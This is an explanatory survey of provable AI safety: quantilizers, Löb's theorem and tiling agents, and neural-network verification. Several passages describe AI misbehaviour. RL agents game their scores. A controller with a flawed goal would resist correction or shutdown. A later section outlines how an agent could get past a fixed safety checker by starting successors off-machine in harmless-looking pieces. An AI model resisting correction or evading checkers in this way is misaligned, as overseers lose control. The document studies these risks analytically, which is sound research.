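The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. Kosoy and Pathak proved a weaker bound of about T^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and the language model GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to √T.

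The efficient algorithm requires the arms and the outcomes each to form a ball, and each hypothesis to consist of linear equations. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), which is the natural shape for the probabilities of a finite list of results. In another case, learning is hard even though finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy. They call their result a small step towards solving alignment. That seems fair, because the result removes the need for an exact hypothesis in one narrow setting, but the reward function is still given. Kosoy's PreDCA is a separate proposal for where the agent's goal would come from.

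Infra-Bayesian guarantees still hold under some kinds of approximation. If an engineer replaces a set of possibilities with a larger one that is easier to describe, the worst case over the larger set is still a valid lower bound, though perhaps a useless one. Replacing it with a smaller set can exclude the possibility that occurs, in which case the guarantee may no longer hold.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

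Quantilizers need only a trusted source of actions, not a list of world models. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as an alternative to maximisers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the actions that trusted people would take by how much money each would make, then picks one at random from the top 10%.

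The guarantee follows in two steps. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, this gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ D(a)/q · c(a) = (1/q) · expected cost under D

So if the trusted people's actions have an expected cost of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. Suppose experienced operators choose plans for the ten-step machine with an average 1.5% chance of harm. A quantilizer that picks from the 30% of their plans with the largest output has at most a 5% chance of harm, even if nobody has worked out the risk of a fast step.

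A quantilizer has to sample whole plans, because if it quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a dangerous sequence can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee weakens if actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. Suppose nine out of ten demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth has a hidden cost of 9. The hidden effects average to zero, so the demonstrations seem harmless. If the tenth action has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it every time and loses 9. If the hidden benefits are unbounded, there is no guarantee, and Carey proves that plain imitation is then the only safe strategy.

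Quantilizers are the easiest of these agents to run. Carey built quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate the best demonstrations in three simulated tasks where the stated score differed from the real goal. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theorem applied.

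As Carey explains, a real quantilizer has only samples from the trusted distribution, and its network only approximates the right choice among them. With 380 recorded pinball games, the top 1% was about four games. An imperfect network may also take actions that no demonstrator would take, and the factor of 1/q does not limit the risk from those actions.

Even an exact quantilizer is only guaranteed to have an expected cost of at most 1/q times that of its demonstrators. If the demonstrators share a bad habit, the quantilizer may repeat it up to 1/q times as often. The bound loosens as the task gets harder. If only one in a billion of the demonstrators' plans would succeed, q has to be about one in a billion to make success likely, and the bound then allows about a billion times the demonstrators' expected cost.

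## Keeping the guarantee when an agent builds its successor

The guarantees for pessimists, delegating learners and quantilizers each cover one exact algorithm. If an agent rewrites its algorithm, or writes another agent and runs it on a different computer, the proof no longer covers the program that is acting. The natural remedy is to require the agent to prove that its successor is safe before running it, and to require each successor to do the same. But an agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself.

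### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. T could be the standard axioms of arithmetic together with a world model. People who trust T can easily see that the agent is safe, because they believe that whatever T proves is true.

The agent now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't list everything the successor will ever do, so it tries to copy the people's argument:

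1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program. It can't establish step 2, because of *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The theorem states that if T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ. T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves.

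The derivation starts from the assumption that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves provides a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "□L → φ". T can then prove each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | T can check its own proof of line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | T can combine proofs |
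| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | T can combine proofs |
| 5 | □L → □□L | T can check any proof of L |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → φ | Line 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | L | Line 7 and the definition of L |
| 9 | □L | T can check its own proof of line 8 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption means that T proves its own consistency, and line 10 is a contradiction. T can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

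For the agent, φ is "this action is safe". To prove step 2 for every action, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They called an agent design *tiling* if it approves successors built on the same pattern, by analogy with identical tiles covering a floor.

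Earlier, time limits made some undecidable questions decidable, but they don't solve this problem. T can prove that if φ has a proof of at most 100 symbols, then φ is true, because every string up to that length can be checked. But checking them all means doing the successor's work in advance. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for provers with limited resources.

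### Why a better choice of successor doesn't help

The Löbian obstacle applies to the most ordinary successor, one that works exactly like its parent. Choosing another successor that acts on proofs in T doesn't help, because the general argument for it also needs step 2. People often confuse this obstacle with a different problem, that some safe changes have no proof of safety. That problem is real, as the results of Moser and colleagues on self-improvement show, but a search can usually work around it by choosing a different program that does have a proof.

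The agent could avoid step 2 by analysing what a particular successor does, without relying on the fact that the successor acts on proofs. Verification tools already work this way, for example when they use a ranking function to prove that a program halts. This kind of analysis is enough for an agent that replaces one sorting routine with a faster one.

The difficulty comes with long chains of successors, where the millionth agent may use design principles that the first agent doesn't understand. The first agent then can't analyse that agent's design line by line. It needs a general argument, such as "each agent builds only safe agents, so they will all be safe", which depends on trusting the proofs of later agents. The obstacle therefore matters little for small edits to a known program, but much more for a process that people start and then leave to run.

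In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his 2013 announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky says he wants proofs in order to avoid a separate risk of catastrophe at each self-modification. He grants that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defends it by analogy with chess. He argues that somebody who can't say how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power doesn't understand the game well enough to build a player with limited computing power.

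### Ways around the obstacle, and what they cost

A theory can prove things about weaker theories. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The hundredth successor uses plain T and can't approve another in the same way.

The chain of successors is finite even if the first agent starts at an infinite level. Infinite levels are numbered with infinite *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For instance, an agent at the first infinite level has to choose a finite level for its successor, and each later successor's level must be lower still.

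Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, can prove for any particular height that every strategy beats a hydra of that height, but it can't prove that every strategy beats every hydra. Adding the axiom that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true makes this general statement provable. A successor without that axiom can't prove it, and may be unable to prove some useful results too.

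Another idea is an endless chain of theories, numbered from 0, in which each theory assumes that whatever the next one proves is true. The simplest version is inconsistent. Raising every theory's number by one turns a proof in theory 0 into a proof in theory 1. Theory 0's assumption about theory 1 therefore extends to its own proofs, and Löb's theorem then implies that theory 0 proves every statement.

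Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by having theory n trust theory n + 1 only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each theory can prove this for its own number but not for all numbers, so it can no longer raise the numbers in a proof. The chain is now consistent and never gets weaker. However, theory 0 proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be false.

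False beliefs of this kind can make an agent put off its task forever. In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent must press a button at some point, but may wait if it can prove that a successor will press it. If every agent in the chain proves that a later one will press the button, none of them ever does. A deadline would prevent this, because some agent would be the last one able to press the button.

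Their other method, *parametric polymorphism*, adds an unspecified whole number κ to the theory. Under a new axiom, if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the conclusion is slightly weaker than the statement proved.

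The axiom is consistent for any value of κ, so outside observers can choose κ as large as they like and conclude that the agent is safe for that many steps. According to a comment under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the agents never learn anything about κ, so no agent discovers that it has run out, and each can approve another. The post tried to extend the method to infinite ordinals, but its author later found an error. It also remains unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe something about κ.

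In one failed self-referential safety rule, an action passes if it is safe or if T proves that it passes. The rule is meant to let an agent accept an action after any number of layers of proof. But the rule implies that if T proves an action passes, then it passes, which is the assumption in Löb's theorem. T therefore proves that every action passes, however dangerous it is.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

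These methods all let the parent approve a successor without knowing what it will do. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares explain why this is important. A parent that could predict its successor's every action would already be as capable as the successor. A parent building a more capable successor therefore has to reason about it abstractly, as a beginner can predict losing to a grandmaster without predicting any of the moves. Fallenstein and Soares call this *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

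The usual model of a rational agent calculates the expected utility of building a successor by working out what the successor would do after every possible observation. Fallenstein and Soares instead want a kind of self-trust in which the agent trusts how its successor makes decisions. They regard agents that rely on proofs as the best formal model available in 2015, but doubt that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They describe this self-trust as a requirement and review partial solutions, but have no complete method for achieving it.

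Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a limited form of self-trust in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic, in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They assume that a certain enormous infinite set exists, which the logic can't prove. With this assumption, HOL4 can construct a model of its own logic and prove, for a given statement φ, that if the logic proves φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem allows this because the trusted proofs can't use the extra assumption. The result is therefore trust in a slightly weaker system, like one step down the chain from T₁₀₀ to T₉₉. An infinite series of such assumptions allows a version of parametric polymorphism.

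### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99.9% confident in its successor's conclusions may therefore avoid the obstacle. But using probabilities creates a new difficulty, mentioned in Yudkowsky's announcement, because new evidence can lower a probability, while a proof stays valid however many facts one adds. Even if a successor is 99% sure that a plan is safe, its parent may know something that makes the plan look dangerous.

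An agent that reasons about its own probabilities also has to avoid paradoxes. One example is the sentence G, "the probability I assign to G is below one half". If the agent knows that it assigns G a probability of 30%, it also knows that G is true and should assign it 100%. If it knows that it assigns 70%, it also knows that G is false and should assign it 0%.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found a way out in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They require the agent to know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly:

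if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The agent then assigns G a probability of exactly one half. It is certain that this probability lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, but gives only even odds that it is below 50%. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities of this kind can be assigned consistently to every sentence. The agent can trust itself in the sense that it knows its present beliefs almost perfectly, but this doesn't tell it how to choose a successor. Demski and colleagues also note that the system isn't computationally feasible.

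*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that can in principle run and that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. A *logical inductor* sets these prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

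Logical inductors come to trust their own future beliefs. If an inductor learns only that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement about 90% or more now, before doing the later calculations. It also becomes nearly certain that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, even as that length grows quickly. Neither result conflicts with Gödel's or Löb's theorems, because the inductor is never certain and the length is always finite.

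These results concern the long run, and an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The results are also about future beliefs, while an agent that builds a successor needs to know what the successor will do with its beliefs.

### A theorem about agents that don't want to change themselves

*Understanding Trust* replaces proofs of safety with preferences. Under its definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other agent. A property tiles if the agent at earlier times trusts itself at later times to keep the property.

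In the formal setting, a policy assigns an action to each observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which fix in advance how the agent will respond to another observation. For each self-modification, there is another action that looks the same from the outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

The agent follows *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses to pay, since paying can only lose money. But before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so the ordinary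 agent would want to modify itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no need to modify itself.

The main theorem covers a version of the theory that chooses one action at a time. It has five assumptions:

- **Fine-grained fairness:** a self-modification is worth exactly as much as the outwardly identical action combined with freely choosing the later action it would have forced.
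- **Limited self-modification:** each self-modification fixes the response to only one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** the agent expects a later action chosen by calculating the best combination to be at least as good as any particular later action it could name now.
- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination.
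- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows the updateless rule, without necessarily knowing which actions the rule will select.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modification to every ordinary action. The proof compares a series of expected values:

1. By fairness, the self-modification is worth the same as pretending to modify and later choosing the forced action.
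2. Replacing the pretence with the best ordinary action now can't lower the value.
3. Replacing the forced action with the best later action can't lower it either.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it leaves the later action to a calculation of the best combination.
5. By action coordination, that calculation gives the same result as the updateless rule.
6. The agent already knows that it will follow the rule, so this value is simply that of the best ordinary action now.

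Suppose a robot can charge its battery now and must later take a long or a short delivery route. Charging is worth 10 units if it later takes the long route and 6 if it takes the short one. Charging while modifying itself to commit to the short route is therefore worth 6. The robot expects its later self to choose the long route, so charging and leaving the choice open is worth 10.

A different example shows why the agent needs action coordination. The agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the second time, it presses red the first time too, because green then red would earn nothing. Modifying itself to press green both times would earn $10, so the agent would strictly prefer to do that.

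"No strict preference" also allows ties. In the delivery example, a self-modification that fixes the long route is also worth 10, and the theorem does not rule out the robot choosing it. A designer who wants the program to stay unchanged would have to add a tie-breaking rule.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and describe the limits on self-modification as severe. Faith in joint argmax is also a strong assumption, since it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They say this assumption almost violates the principle that an agent shouldn't have to predict its successor in detail.

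### Dropping omniscience

A later unsigned paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, summarizes the theorem's requirements as a coherent prior and logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of one's beliefs. Neither is among the five named assumptions, but the proof uses ordinary probabilities throughout, and an agent that always knows the value of its own future calculations is close to logically omniscient.

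The paper allows the agent to make mistakes. If the agent's belief about its later choice is wrong by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. Mistakes about coordination and its own procedure add to this bound. When the agent faces the same choices repeatedly, it learns their values, and under further conditions the average error falls to zero.

One of those conditions is that the agent learns nothing about its choice in one situation from its choice in the other. To drop this condition, the paper either restricts the guarantee to situations where the agent's actual choice does well whatever the other action is, or requires the agent to explore. An exploring agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely.

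Exploration is dangerous if some combination leads to a trap. Kosoy's delegating agent avoids this problem by asking an advisor. An average error that approaches zero is also a weak guarantee when changes can't be undone. Suppose an agent wrongly prefers a self-modification in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million rounds it has made seven such errors, an average of 0.000007 per round and still falling, but any one of those errors could have permanently replaced the agent. The proof also assumes that the successor uses the same inductor as its parent, and the paper leaves open the case of a separate inductor.

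Demski and colleagues planned to drop the assumption of omniscience by combining updateless decision theory with logical induction. The two fit together badly because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are its least accurate. They want an agent that uses later information unless it has a reason not to.

They illustrate this with a version of the $10 problem in which the coin is biased and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. It is not yet clear how to make an agent treat the results of its own calculations in the same way.

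Demski has since given these questions lower priority. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, he now studies agents that update on evidence in the normal way, which he considers closer to what happens at AI companies. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and an AI's progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. This is closer to the practical problem of alignment, but harder in one respect, because an inductor's trust in its own future beliefs doesn't automatically extend to a different inductor. People can check an AI's record on questions they have already settled, but a good record there may not carry over to questions about values, which they may never settle.

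### Keeping the top level fixed

A simpler proposal is to forbid changes to the part of the agent that checks safety. The agent can learn and rewrite everything else, but each action still has to pass the same checker, so no new checker ever needs approval. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement suggested an AI with fixed algorithms for thinking and deciding, and a database of beliefs that can change. The commenter noticed a flaw in this design, since the fixed goal has meaning only through beliefs, which can change. Another common objection is that any very capable AI can in effect modify itself, because it can perform any calculation. The commenter replied that calculating what a program would do is different from running it with the power to alter other programs.

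That reply works only while the agent's calculations stay inside the machine. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, criticise models that treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so building another agent is an ordinary action. The agent could rent a computer and start a new program there, or persuade a person to do so. The fixed checker never runs on that computer, so it can evaluate only the original action of starting the program. To get that action approved, the agent has to show that the new program is safe. If the new program acts on proofs, the Löbian obstacle returns.

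The checker could instead forbid the agent from starting any other agent. This rule is sensible for a limited system, but violations are hard to recognise when the agent can send messages or write code for people to use, because it can move a successor off the machine in pieces that each look harmless.

Current self-improving systems rely on a fixed outer level. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that even the most sophisticated remain tied to external benchmarks. A fixed verifier is probably the better choice for an automated search too, provided the agents the search produces can act only through channels the verifier covers. A theory of tiling becomes necessary when people can't enforce that limit. It is also useful as a precaution, since a fixed verifier is safer around an agent that doesn't want to get past it.

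### Preserving the wrong goal

These results hold whether or not the goal is a good one. The theorem in *Understanding Trust* applies to any utility function that satisfies its assumptions. Suppose the designers of the ten-step machine ask for the largest output but forget the 5% limit on harm. A controller that tiles perfectly will pass this goal on to every successor, and none of them will have a reason to add the limit.

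Stability can even make the mistake harder to correct. The theorem implies that the agent doesn't want to modify itself, but not that it will let people modify it. If the designers later try to add the limit, the controller can predict that its output will fall, which gives it a reason to resist. Demski and colleagues treat this as a separate application of tiling, in which the AI has to trust people enough not to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to shut it down. Designers who aren't sure the goal is right therefore need each successor to keep that trust even more than they need it to keep the goal.

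## Proving properties of neural networks and AI-written code

Before an agent can pass a property on to its successors, somebody has to prove that the first agent has it. Today's most capable agents are neural networks inside ordinary software. The network is a long calculation that uses numbers, called parameters, set during training. The software gives the network its inputs, carries out its commands and can refuse some of them. Researchers verify the two parts with different methods, and have made much more progress on the software.

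### Bounding a network with two neurons

In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Engineers call this rule a ReLU. Suppose a network has one input x, between −2 and 2, and two such neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x + 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x)

The output, y = h₁ − h₂, must never exceed 1.2. Testing can't prove this, because x has infinitely many possible values. *Bound propagation* instead calculates a range for each neuron that holds for every possible x. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it combines the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 2, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only when x is zero or below.

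A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line. Over this range, h₁ is never above 0.75x + 1.5 and h₂ is never below 0.75x, so y is at most 1.5. The second line could have any slope from 0 to 1, but slopes of 0 and 1 give looser bounds of 3 and 2, so good verifiers search for the best slopes.

Since 1.5 is still above the limit, the verifier turns to *branch-and-bound*, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one:

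1. If x is at most 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1.
2. If x is at least 0, then y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. If a bound were still too loose, the verifier would split that case again or look for an input that breaks the requirement.

Each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons. Tight bounds let a verifier settle huge numbers of these cases at once.

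### Logic puzzles inside networks

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes every clause in a set true, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 0 when this clause is true and 1 when it is false. A network can add up the outputs of one such neuron for each clause and a few more that output something positive whenever an input is strictly between 0 and 1. The total can then be zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

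*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen verifiers solved them all, so verification is manageable in many cases, though not in the worst ones.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have even harder worst cases. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each position in a text attends to a single position instead of a weighted mixture. They prove that deciding whether some text makes such a transformer answer "yes" is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. The proof uses transformers that can count to 2^(2^N), although their size grows only polynomially with N. The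 shortest text that gets a "yes" can be about that long, and for N = 10 its length has 309 digits.

Real language models only accept texts up to a maximum length, which excludes these extreme examples. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) still allows about 10^4,700 texts of 1,000 tokens. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) finds only a few works on verifying transformers, and says that researchers have yet to explore which general questions about them are decidable.

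### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In the competition, each verifier had to prove a given property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results for five kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
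|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The original attempts to verify the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three verifiers now settle all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

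VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger. Even small networks can be hard to verify, and the winner left many problems about the tiny transformers unresolved. The property to be proved for every image classifier in the table was that small changes to an image don't change its label, which is far from alignment.

The sentence classifiers are closer to a safety requirement for a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier then checks every point in a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of the sentence. The proof does not cover the language model or any new rewording that falls outside the box.

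Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, both when running the verifier and when running the network. An output that is 1.1999999 in exact arithmetic could be computed as 1.2000001, which would exceed a limit of 1.2.

The competition also had no certificates for checking claims of proof. Entrants lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a right one, but the organisers could usually detect a false proof only if another verifier found a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and reports a proof if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs. Another, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. These claims may be correct, but the designers of that benchmark had removed the images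 for which they could find a counterexample, so a false claim would probably go unnoticed.

Certificates will become more important as AI writes the verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-placed entrant, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner in the main track, and the organisers found no wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal.

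A search can choose networks that are easy to verify, but this can mean accepting lower accuracy. One benchmark includes two image classifiers trained to resist small changes to an image. The first labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% that the label is correct and that no small change alters it. The second, a wider version, labels 85.4% correctly, but the proved share falls to 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time more than twice as often. A search that ranked designs by accuracy alone would choose the wider network.

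### Certificates that a network can learn

A controller needs a broader guarantee than a classifier because it has to behave well in every state the machine may reach, for as long as it runs. A *Lyapunov function* makes it possible to check this one step at a time. It gives each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. Under mild conditions, the machine must then approach the target. A *barrier function* instead separates the starting states from the forbidden ones, as W did for the moving point early in the discussion of the search for certificates.

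Suppose a machine's state consists of two readings, x and y. At each step the new x is the old y, and the new y is half the old x. The obvious candidate V = |x| + |y| does not decrease at every step, because it stays at 1 when the machine moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0). This counterexample suggests giving y more weight. With V = |x| + 1.5|y|, the value after one step is 0.75|x| + |y|, which is lower everywhere except at the target (0, 0).

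Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, so this V is a small neural network. For more complicated machines, training can find the weights. An engineer then combines the controller, the model of the machine and the certificate into a single network, and uses a verifier to check whether V always falls. The verifier checks one step from each state instead of an endless run. Training may discard thousands of candidates, but only one has to pass verification.

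Three verifiers in the competition settled all twelve problems about learned safety certificates for simple control tasks, proving six and refuting six. Another 80 problems concerned the stability of a small drone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 80, and no other verifier proved any of them. The benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a neural network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to the real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

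All of these systems have at most six input variables. A language-model agent has no such short list of input variables, and it is unclear what input a function measuring its distance from misbehaviour would take.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Leike suspected that a workable proof about a large network would have to start from an understanding of its neurons. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The most direct way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64^4 runs, or about 17 million.

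An explanation of how the network works can replace many of those runs. If the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can bound how much attention the other numbers receive and how much they could change the answer, without examining every combination. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding gives shorter proofs. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations.

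Later work applied the method to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine pairs of elements from a mathematical group. Their proof ran only about three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches a network perfectly, and a proof must assume that the remaining errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 100 errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1, but if they are unrelated, the total will usually be between −0.1 and 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could assume the typical case instead of the worst case.

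### Estimates where a proof costs too much

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, develops estimates of this kind, which it calls *heuristic arguments*. They treat events as independent until somebody finds a reason not to. If a network misbehaves only when two internal conditions both hold, and each holds for one input in a thousand, the first estimate is one failure per million inputs. Supporting that figure by random testing would take about three million runs without a failure. If a researcher later finds that the same words trigger both conditions, the estimate could rise to one in a thousand.

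This approach can only work if an explanation exists. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC made this precise with random reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The property it considers is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a thousand inputs ending in ten zeros should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 10^445. ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has a short explanation that a fast procedure can check, and that the procedure would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits. Nobody has proved the conjecture.

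Finding explanations is still difficult in practice, even for very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC could explain networks with 10 and 32 parameters that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, but not one with 432 parameters.

A heuristic argument would be unsound as a verifier, and a search over many designs would tend to find networks whose failures are linked in ways the argument does not account for. Its estimates are therefore better for comparing designs and finding problems than for deciding which design to accept.

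### Programs that come with proofs

Ordinary code is easier to verify than a neural network because its author can organise it around the proof. In the proof assistant Lean, a person writes the specification, and a language model supplies a program and a proof. Lean's small trusted core, the *kernel*, then checks the proof, so people don't have to trust the model. They still have to trust the kernel, the specification and the software that runs the finished program.

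*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) contains 12,504 specifications for programs that a model must write. One is for a program that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires that the result contain only zeros and ones, and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs. The model can use any method of addition.

Nine language models were tested in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust), usually with five attempts per task. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in most of a proof, while Lean needs a more explicit proof.

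| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

The models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the Lean scores were low mostly because the models' Lean training had focused on mathematics.

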